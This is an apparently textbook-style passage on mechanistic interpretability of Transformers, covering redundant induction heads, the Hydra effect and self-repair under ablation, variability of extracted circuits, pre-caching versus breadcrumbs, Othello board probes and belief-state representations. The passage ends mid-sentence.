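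An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head raises the score of "Lovelace". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before, like the record in Rofin and colleagues' second toy task. At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the position where this record is "Ada" and copies the token there, "Lovelace".

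### Eight heads where one is enough

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no other hidden layers. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, and the network had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the matching character earlier in the sequence and copy the label after it.

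For a long stretch of training, the network only guessed between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. During this drop, all eight heads in the second layer began to attend at least somewhat more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Head 3 was the strongest and the first to form.

The network still got 98% of sequences right when Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer. Switching off Head 3 and keeping the other seven lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The others were weaker individually (Head 2 alone reached 75%), but their contributions added up. Switching off any one of them had almost no visible effect.

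Singh and colleagues did not use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and would favour backups of this kind. They also found redundancy in the first layer, where three previous-token heads fed the induction heads. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads without the other two.

To test whether the network needed several induction heads to learn, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, and repeated this for each head. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy on the training sequences, but the sudden drop in loss came later than in the full network. When they trained Head 3 together with any one other head, the loss curve was close to the full network's.

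### Why extra heads speed up learning

The 100 neurons with squared weights from the previous section suggest one reason why several heads learn the same job. Their combined output starts at 0.01, whereas a single neuron's would start at 0.0001. For a given error, both outputs grow at the same percentage rate, so the single neuron takes about twice as long to reach half the target.

An induction circuit has even more parts that depend on one another. Singh and colleagues divided it into three: recording the previous token, matching the current token to that record, and copying the label. They compared it to a model that learns a product of three quantities, abc. The slope of the loss with respect to a is proportional to bc, so when all three are small, none of them changes much. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time, then drops suddenly.

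The other parts learn faster when one is already in place. When Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect previous-token record from the start, the drop in loss took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. The first induction head to form may help later ones in the same way, because the later ones can use the same previous-token heads. This would explain why Head 1 was the second to form in the full network, although it was the third slowest when trained alone. It may also explain why several heads survived in this network but only one copy did in the three-layer diagonal network, where the copies shared no weights.

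The retraining experiment is good evidence that parallel heads speed up learning, at least in this small network, but it doesn't show that they persist for that reason. Gradient descent changes the weights according to the current loss, so a head can't persist because it was useful earlier in training. A simpler explanation is that once the loss is close to zero, the gradient is too small to remove heads that the network no longer needs.

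Singh and colleagues also considered whether later heads form to correct earlier heads' errors. Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If the other heads had specialised in those sequences, they should have done better on them than on the rest. But Head 5 got only 56% of them right, compared with 65% of all sequences, which suggests that they were simply harder.

Another test gave some support to the idea. Singh and colleagues forced each head to attend only to the correct label, so that any remaining errors came from copying. Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the five labels, and Heads 1 and 5, which had formed later, copied those two almost perfectly. But Head 3 now made only 58 errors in total, and Head 1 was the only other head that seemed to specialise in them. Singh and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too mixed to decide the question.

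### The Hydra effect

The eight induction heads are all in the last layer, so switching one off cannot change what the others compute. The network still works without it because the other heads were already contributing. In a deeper network, later layers can also respond when an earlier part is switched off.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such responses in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a particular athlete plays. For each attention layer, they compared two measures of importance:

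- The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer.
- The total effect is the change in that score when the layer's output is swapped for its output on a different prompt.

The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since the swap may also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller in most layers. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

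The model's MLP layers also compensated. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that had raised it was missing. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Researchers who had earlier seen backup heads in GPT-2 suspected that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent itself might occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

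### Compensation without a spare copy

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, compensates when a single attention head is removed. They used a million tokens of ordinary text from its training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

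Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B and other models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much removing the head would change the score.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, where no later head or neuron could compensate. Only layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, could still respond. If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left.

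Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and one head supplies 0.5 of it. Without normalisation, removing the head would reduce the score to 9.5. If removing the head also lowers the normalisation divisor enough to scale up the remaining score by 2%, the result is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score has dropped by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the network has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as a rough guide, because a few extreme values can dominate such percentages.

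Reduced suppression, the response McGrath and colleagues saw in MLP layers, doesn't require a spare copy either. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the MLP compensation to small sets of neurons that behave like this, although the neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

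Other self-repair seems to involve spare capacity. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine a running guess at the next token, and that a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. In GPT-2, certain heads copy a name from earlier in the text, and backup heads in later layers copy names only when the first group is missing. The backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, so replacing the first group is not their only function. Feeding the first group's input directly to the backup heads made them start copying, as this account predicts.

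Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against it as a general explanation. In their experience, later heads do not seem to compensate for missing induction and previous-token heads. This is compatible with the redundancy that Singh and colleagues found, because the induction heads in that study worked at the same time and did not need to respond to one another.

### Induction heads that change jobs

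If several heads can do a job, training could replace one with another without losing the ability. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for this in the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for any one token. Xu tested saved copies of each model from different stages of training on random token sequences that contained a repeated pattern. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions on average.

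Induction heads appeared early in all three models, but the set of heads doing this job changed during training. Only about a third of the heads that qualified either when the ability first appeared or at the end of training qualified at both times. In OLMo, the set changed only because new heads joined, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest early heads. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE initially attended to the correct position 165 and 156 times as strongly as to other positions. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

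A head can stop matching the induction pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu also ablated the heads that had faded. Removing them lowered accuracy on the repeated patterns by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed in Pythia, but made almost no difference at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains.

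In OLMoE, removing the faded heads still reduced performance by 4.0 points at the end of training, down from 10.3. The two strongest heads had started attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token after that occurrence. Finding the earlier occurrence can be one step of induction, so these heads had apparently taken on a different role in the same circuit.

These results support replacement in Pythia, but only partial replacement in OLMoE and none in OLMo. Xu had only one training run of each model. By the end of training, the models completed just 4% to 5% of the random patterns correctly, so removing even random heads could shift the result noticeably. Xu therefore compared each ablation with several ablations of random heads from the same layers. The experiments do not establish why the early heads faded, or whether their replacements had to be in place first.

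### Different circuits, same computation

Researchers often describe how a model does a task by finding a circuit, a small set of the model's parts and connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits carry out different computations. Their task was a longer version of the induction pattern, in which a model read five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and had to produce the target.

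Researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, some using common words and others using rare ones. The extraction method removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. Circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. In the largest model, two such repeated runs shared only 38.5% of all the connections that either had found, compared with 36.6% for runs on words of different frequencies.

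Connections that appeared at only one word frequency also helped at others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to all frequencies, accuracy at other frequencies improved 81% to 97% as much as at their own. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections found at most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. The previous-token and induction heads belonged almost entirely to the part common to all frequencies.

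The method can find different circuits in the same network when the network has redundant routes. If either of two routes is enough, the method can remove the first without changing the output, but then it has to keep the second. If it tries the second route first, it removes that one and keeps the first. Tiny differences in the data can determine which route remains. The 75 circuits are therefore alternative descriptions of five trained networks, and they don't show that training produced 15 mechanisms in each.

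The circuit found for a task also depends on the extraction method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two methods on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared on average only 23% of the attention heads and MLP layers that appeared in either. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Whether hierarchical data produces redundancy

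Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trace both induction heads and the Hydra effect to the structure of the training data. In an article about football, for example, the topic influences every paragraph, so each paragraph provides evidence about it. Let z be the topic and x₁ to xₘ the paragraphs. If the paragraphs are independent once the topic is known, then

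log p(z | x₁, …, xₘ) = log p(z) + Σᵢ eᵢ(z, xᵢ) − log p(x₁, …, xₘ),

where eᵢ is the log-probability of paragraph i given the topic. The evidence from different paragraphs simply adds up. Rohweder and colleagues argue that gradient descent will then build separate parts to process each source of evidence, provided that learning one source barely interferes with learning another. Like colour and shape in the fruit classifier, these sources are different predictors of the same thing, so losing one may not matter much.

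They tested this on small Transformers with two kinds of artificial data. In the hierarchical data, a hidden variable for the whole sequence influenced every segment. The other data had similar surface statistics but no such variable. Models trained on the hierarchical data had far stronger induction heads and compensated far more for the loss of a single head. Compensation for whole missing layers was weaker, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

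In a larger experiment, one model learned from text generated by a hierarchical grammar and another from text in which each token depended only on the few before it. The first model developed induction heads and the Hydra effect, as OLMo-1B did on natural language, but the second did not.

These comparisons change the training data directly, so they are better evidence about causes than a correlation across existing models. But removing the hierarchy also removed any benefit from using distant parts of the text, so the experiments don't show whether redundancy comes from hierarchy in particular or from any data in which distant text is useful. Rohweder and colleagues call hierarchy an absolute necessity, but Singh and colleagues trained a network on a task in which each answer depended on a single matching example, and it still formed several induction heads.

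The theory also has gaps. It requires *every* pair of evidence sources to have nearly unrelated gradients. Rohweder and colleagues checked this by reporting the smallest similarity between the gradients of any two heads, but that value can be close to zero even if most pairs are similar.

The theorem on the Hydra effect also states that removing one of the specialised parts does not lower the correct token's score on average. This is a stronger claim than the partial repair that McGrath and colleagues measured. The theorem assumes diminishing returns, which would normally reduce the loss but not eliminate it. For example, if the score is the square root of the total evidence and two parts each supply 1 unit, removing one lowers the score from 1.41 to 1. This loss of 0.41 is smaller than the score of 1 that either part would produce alone.

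### What removing one head at a time can miss

Singh and colleagues could tell redundant heads from unused ones by switching off all but one of the second-layer heads. In the first layer, removing heads one at a time suggested that only one previous-token head mattered much. Testing each first-layer head with each second-layer head revealed the other two previous-token heads.

Larger models have too many combinations of heads to test them all. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads, which can form 8,128 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Measuring direct effects helps, because it can identify a head that contributes strongly even if later layers compensate for its removal. Rushing and Nanda also recommend keeping the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation, and replacing a head's output with its output on other text instead of with zeros. They still consider ablating one head at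 a time useful for finding the most important heads, since self-repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest.

A large drop in performance can also be misleading, because the ablated parts may be needed for many tasks. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers hurt the task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with the other. For circuits made of individual neurons, the average differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

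Even a complete set of ablations on a trained network can't show which parts it needed in order to learn. Singh and colleagues' trained network scored only 75% when Head 2 was the only active head in the second layer. But when they trained the network with Head 2 as that layer's only active head from the start, it learned the task almost perfectly.

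## Features that do not help predict the next token

Training scores a language model only on the next token at each position, but probes often find more information in the activity there than that prediction needs. They can read the state of squares on a game board that don't affect the next move, or partly predict tokens several places ahead. Random starting weights may supply some simple features of this kind, but tracking a game board takes computation that a network has to learn.

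### Three paths for the gradient

Rofin and colleagues traced such features back to the parts of the gradient that produce them. Pick one position i and one layer, and let r be the residual stream there. The total loss is the sum of the losses Lⱼ on the predictions made at every position j. Rofin and colleagues compute the gradient twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient on r. A stop-gradient leaves the network's outputs unchanged but treats r as a constant when working out how the loss responds to the weights. If Lⱼˢᵍ is the loss with the stop-gradient in place, the total gradient splits exactly into three parts:

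- direct learning: ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢˢᵍ
- pre-caching: Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼˢᵍ), summed over all j other than i
- circuit sharing: Σ ∇Lⱼˢᵍ, summed over all j

Direct learning shapes r through its effect on the prediction at the same position. Pre-caching shapes r through its effect on predictions at later positions, which can use r through attention. Circuit sharing doesn't depend on r's effect on any prediction. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position, so weight updates driven by other computations can also change r.

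A model with two positions illustrates the split. Each position stores its input multiplied by the same weight, so h₁ = wx₁ and h₂ = wx₂. Only the second position makes a prediction, h₁ + h₂, and its target is x₁ + x₂. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and w starts at 0, the loss ½(3w − 3)² has an initial slope of −9 with respect to w. Holding h₁ constant when differentiating gives −6. For the first position, the shared part is this −6, the pre-cached part is the remaining −3, and the direct part is zero because that position makes no prediction.

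Now suppose the second position only has to predict x₂ and uses h₂ alone. The slope is −4, and all of it is shared. Training still raises w to 1, so the first position stores x₁ although no prediction uses it. This makes h₁ a by-product, and erasing it would not change the loss. A pre-cached feature, by contrast, lowers the total loss because later predictions use it.

In the Majority task described earlier, ten random tokens are followed by repeats of whichever was most frequent. At the fourth token, direct learning does not train the network to encode the most frequent token so far, because the fifth token is random. At the tenth token, the next token is the most frequent one, so direct learning trains an attention head to compute it. Because the head's weights are shared across positions, it also computes the most frequent token so far at the fourth position. Later positions could use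 this early result, but they can also count the original tokens. Rofin and colleagues found that weight sharing accounted for most of the feature's growth at the random tokens before the tenth, and that the pattern reversed at the tenth.

Sharing can spread a feature only if it helps at some position, either with that position's own prediction or with a later one. If the feature doesn't help with any position's own prediction, the original training signal has to come from pre-caching.

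### Crediting and cutting the paths

To measure each path's contribution, Rofin and colleagues train a network and fit a linear probe, which gives the direction w that encodes the feature. They then repeat the training run with the same random seed and data order. At each step, they compare the current network with the finished one using

R = ½(w·r_now − w·r_final)²

and calculate how quickly each part of the gradient reduces R. Adding this up over training gives each path a share of the credit. For SGD with small steps, the shares add up to approximately the whole reduction in R. Their networks used Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the size of its past gradients, so they kept a separate running average for each path and rescaled all three by the same amount.

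They also trained networks with paths cut. *Myopic* training stops the loss at one position from influencing the activity at earlier positions, which removes pre-caching. *Untied* training uses one set of weights for the first half of the sequence and another for the second, which stops sharing between the halves.

On Majority, every version reached at least 96% accuracy on the first token of the second half. On Conditioned Majority, the earlier task about tokens that follow an "A", the myopic networks, tied or untied, reached only 76%, while the others reached 99% or more. In both tasks, probes decoded the currently useless feature least reliably when both paths were cut, and restoring either path improved their reliability.

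Sharing didn't always help, however. On Conditioned Majority, the untied network encoded the previous token better than the ordinary one. Pre-caching clearly built this feature in the untied network, but no path stood out in the ordinary one. Rofin and colleagues suggest that shared gradients from the second half led the ordinary network to learn a less robust shortcut.

### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

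Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the term pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* for one of two possible explanations of why activity at one position helps later predictions. Under the other, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for the current token also happen to be useful later, so a network can do nearly as well when each position optimises only its own prediction. To test this, they trained models that way, which they called myopic training, and named the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap.

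They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number xₙ and a switch. When the switch is off, the network has to output xₙ. When it is on, the network has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The current output does not depend on sin(10xₙ), but an efficient network computes it as soon as xₙ arrives and stores it so that later positions can add up the stored values. Without stored values, a single layer has to compute ten sines at once. With the switch on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer Transformer reached a normalised error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic one and 1.26 for always answering zero.

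With the switch on only 1% of the time, each sine has a 90% chance of never being used. The ordinary network still stored the sines and reached an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network. Linear probes could read sin(10xₙ) after the first layer. The probes could not have calculated it from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship.

The result was very different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter networks with the GPT-2 architecture on passages of 64 tokens.

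| Training method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network kept about 94% of that benefit. Another network received the earlier positions' activity from the frozen ordinary network and was trained only to improve its current predictions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so preparing for later tokens worsened the current prediction very little. Both results favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which features learned for the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

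The gap grew with model size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But these models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so the gap may partly reflect how well each size adapts to a new training rule.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. They trained four-layer Transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. These Transformers also differed from the larger model in their data and vocabulary and trained for only 1,000 steps, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

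The two studies also stop the gradient at different places. In Wu and colleagues' version, the weights that produce keys and values still learn from the losses at later positions. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the keys and values, which would leave those weights to learn only from each position's attention to itself. This removes more than the incentive to prepare for later tokens, and could explain part of the larger gap.

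Features for simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well on the myopic TinyStories models as on the ordinary ones, and direct learning contributed more than pre-caching in every layer. The exception among the features tested was a token's position in the original story, to which pre-caching contributed more than direct learning in the two middle layers. The models received only 64-token excerpts starting at random points, so they had to infer this position from the content.

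### Othello squares that do not affect the next move

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping each other's discs. Researchers train Transformers on lists of moves, without showing them the board, and then probe for the colour of the disc on each square. To predict a legal move, a network needs to know only the discs that affect which moves are legal.

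Rofin and colleagues called an occupied square useful at a given moment if changing its disc's colour would change the set of legal moves. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones in every layer of a six-layer Transformer, and the difference grew with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each path's contribution, where a positive number means the path helped build the feature.

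| Path | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no measurable effect on useless squares, but the network still learned to represent them through the other two paths, mostly through sharing. A disc that doesn't affect the next move can affect a later one, so these representations are not necessarily by-products. When Rofin and colleagues removed pre-caching, training became much less stable, the network predicted moves less well, and probes decoded the board much less accurately. The figures in the table come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Each path's contribution also varied considerably during a game.

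The weaker encoding of useless squares may explain a finding by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave an Othello network a small amount of new training to output the whole board. The network often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect boards frequently matched those on the true boards.

In another test, Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and repeated this with many sets of labels. If a network generalises from the board, it should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and its predictions for different boards should be unrelated. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a Transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first criterion and 0.62 on the second. A Transformer without pretraining, given the same examples,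 scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretrained networks were especially likely to treat different boards alike when those boards had the same legal moves.

Rofin and colleagues' result suggests why a probe can succeed on the same kind of network that fails a test of generalisation. Direct learning strengthens the representation of exactly those squares that affect the legal moves, so new training may pick up those squares first. The network also represents the other squares, but less reliably.

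### Which features support look-ahead

A simple probe can often predict tokens several places ahead from a language model's activity at one position. This could be because the model pre-caches features for later tokens, or because the features it uses to predict the next token also happen to be informative about later ones.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Retraining Gemma was too expensive, so they estimated the role of each feature from the finished model. They switched off a feature at one position and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed at that position and the following ones. Let dᵢ₊₁ be the change in the prediction of the next token and dⱼ the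 change for a later token j. The feature's score is

Q = (Σ dⱼ) / dᵢ₊₁, summed over the later tokens.

A high Q means that the feature mainly affects later tokens. Under some approximations, this ratio also estimates how strongly pre-caching would act on the feature compared with direct learning, but only near the end of training. It can't show which path originally produced the feature.

Q ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000 among 14,565 features. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. The feature with the highest score was for programming terms, such as those that define classes and methods. One of the lowest scores was for a feature for the article "An", which strongly constrains the next word. When Rofin and colleagues artificially strengthened high-Q features, Gemma produced more code and punctuation.

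They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features those maps used. Features with a high Q contributed less than features that mainly affected the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead.

The test covers only what a linear map can predict from a single position. A feature that marks an open bracket, for example, may be essential when the bracket closes, but it isn't enough to predict where the bracket will close without the text in between. Such a feature would have a high Q but contribute little to this kind of look-ahead.

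The task also affects how far ahead a network's activity carries information about upcoming tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation before a model's output into a short code and measured how much information the code carried about later tokens. The information faded after the next few tokens on text generated by a grammar, but extended much further on a path-finding task, even when the model was trained only on next-token prediction.

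### What predicting the whole future requires

A *belief state* summarises a sequence so far well enough to give the probability of every possible continuation. If a hidden process generates the sequence, the belief state can be a list of probabilities, one for each state the process might be in. When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule updates this list from η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

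*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who sees "10" instead can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit, and again 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. The two observers make the same next-token prediction but different predictions for the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but has only a one in four chance of being 0 after "10".

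The direct path does not train a network to distinguish these two cases, but the distinction affects the loss one token later. Shai and colleagues argue that a network with the lowest possible loss must therefore keep such distinctions somewhere. This follows from a theorem for recurrent networks, which carry all their information forward in a single state, but it is a hypothesis for Transformers.

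In one experiment, researchers trained a Transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the Transformer's activations to the belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the encoded states, while distances between the next-token predictions explained 31%.

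No single layer encoded all the belief states well. The linear map worked only when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of every layer, which also gave the map more inputs to fit with. This makes sense because the final layer feeds the next-token prediction and can discard distinctions that the prediction doesn't need. The linear encoding appears to result from training rather than necessity, since a hand-built Transformer solves the same task without it.

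These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states. The belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form.

### Separate beliefs about separate parts

Tracking the independent parts of a process separately takes far fewer dimensions than tracking them jointly, and it loses no information because the probabilities multiply. If one part is in state A with probability 0.9 and another is in state B with probability 0.8, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

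*Transformers learn factored representations* tested whether networks track hidden processes separately when five of them together determine each token, which is one of 432. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. Tracking them separately would take 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking every combination. The number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the Transformer's activity fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 by the end. A model with four times as many dimensions gave similar results. Training used no weight decay, so a penalty on the weights cannot explain the compact representation.

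In a further experiment, a random token sometimes replaced the real one. Each token was therefore informative about all five parts or none, and the observer couldn't tell which. This makes beliefs about different parts correlated, so tracking them separately loses information that would improve predictions. At every noise level tested, the networks' representations nonetheless first shrank to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With more noise, they later expanded to recover the lost information. When a random token replaced the real one 20% of the time, they stayed close to the form that tracks each part separately.

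The paper interprets this as a built-in preference for separate parts. But gradient descent may learn the individual parts first because doing so lowers the loss much more than learning the correlations between them. The dimension counts depend on variance, so they could miss information that the network encodes only weakly. In all these processes, the belief about each part corresponded exactly to a prediction of that part's next output. The experiments therefore test how a network arranges useful information and don't show that it keeps information it doesn't need to predict the next token.

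*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to agents that influence one another. Each agent is a simple random machine with a hidden memory, and its outputs become the other agent's inputs. Despite this feedback, an observer who sees everything the agents exchange can update the belief about each one separately, because the exchange fully accounts for their influence on each other. The paper proves that if the two beliefs start out independent, they stay independent.

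Linear probes recovered both agents' belief states from a trained Transformer almost perfectly, with R² of at least 0.992. To test whether the network used these belief states, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one agent's belief state with one from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way from their original values to those given by Bayes' rule for the new belief state. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the belief states than a probe alone provides, although the method did not work well for every process they tried.

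They also trained Transformers on groups of agents that pass messages in a circle. For N agents, representing separate beliefs takes at most 8N dimensions, while representing a joint belief can take up to 9ᴺ − 1. With three to five agents, the number of directions that explained 95% of the variance in the network's activity differed by at most one from the number for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have required 2.5 to 11 times as many directions.

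Hiding one agent's outputs removed this advantage, because the observer could no longer account for everything that passed between the agents. In one set of experiments, the exact belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The trained networks needed an average of 16 directions when given all the outputs and 27 when given only one agent's. A network can need a larger representation to predict fewer outputs because the missing outputs leave more possibilities to track together. All these networks were small and trained on artificial data, and it is unknown whether large language models separate their beliefs in this way.

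### What next-token training does not guarantee

A network can predict every next token perfectly without encoding a belief state in its final layer. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so after the first token the final layer can have the same activations for A and B. A belief state would have to distinguish them at that point, because they lead to different last tokens. The network can still predict the last token by using attention to look back at the first.

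This is consistent with Shai and colleagues' finding that belief states are spread across all the layers. In the ACA example, the first layer still receives the token itself, so the information exists at that position even if the final layer discards it. The theorem also shows only that such a network exists, not that gradient descent would find it.

Training the final layer to predict several future tokens does not guarantee a belief state either. Hu and colleagues use four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The second and third letters match after D and differ after S, but in both cases each is equally likely to be A or B. A network that predicts them separately therefore doesn't need to represent the first letter.

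In some tasks, a network trained on next-token prediction fails to learn even a feature it needs to predict the next token. In the star graph task, several paths lead away from a starting point, and the network has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. After the first step there is only one way forward, so networks quickly learn to follow the path they are on. Only the first step then provides any training signal for finding the right path. Hu and colleagues proved that learning this step is at least as hard as parity, the problem of determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which is known to be difficult for gradient descent. Ordinary Transformers chose the first step at random. A Transformer that also learned to predict backwards from the end of the sequence solved the task.

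A network can also keep distinctions that no future prediction needs. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Once a taxi reaches an intersection, the route it took no longer matters, so two routes to the same intersection with the same destination should lead to the same continuation. An ordinary Transformer always predicted a legal next turn on held-out routes, but it gave the same continuation for only 65% of such pairs.

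Teoh and colleagues added a second training objective, in which a small network predicted the Transformer's next final-layer activity from its current activity and the next token. This raised the share of matching continuations to 71% and reduced the effective number of dimensions in the final layer from 160 to 53. When random detours replaced 75% of the model's chosen turns, it completed 95% of its routes legally, compared with 85% for the ordinary Transformer. Training on several future tokens at once reduced the number of dimensions almost as much, to 58, but left matching continuations at 64%. A smaller representation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has discarded the irrelevant history.

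Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in a Transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

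This may be partly because predicting orbits does not require the force. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. Prediction therefore does not require an accurate value for the mass at any position in the sequence, and the three gradient paths put little pressure on the model to learn one. The sequence gives the positions of both the planet and the sun, so the distance between them can be computed, yet three of the five formulas left it out.

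## Why easy and early features take up more space

A network can represent a feature with much more variance than the feature's role in the output requires. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, each feeding its own output. The first unit switches between −3 and 3, and the second between −1 and 1. With readout weights of 1/3 and 1, both outputs switch between −1 and 1, so the two features contribute equally to the network's output. But the units' variances are 9 and 1, so the first feature accounts for 90% of the layer's variance.

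Lampinen and colleagues studied which features end up with this extra variance after ordinary training. They trained networks to output several statistically independent features, and in most experiments the networks learned all of them almost perfectly. Each feature had its own output, so the features did not compete to predict one label, unlike colour and shape in the fruit classifier.

Let φ(x) be a layer's activity on input x, minus its average over all inputs, and let φ̂(x) be the best linear prediction of that activity from the feature's value alone. The share of variance that the feature explains is

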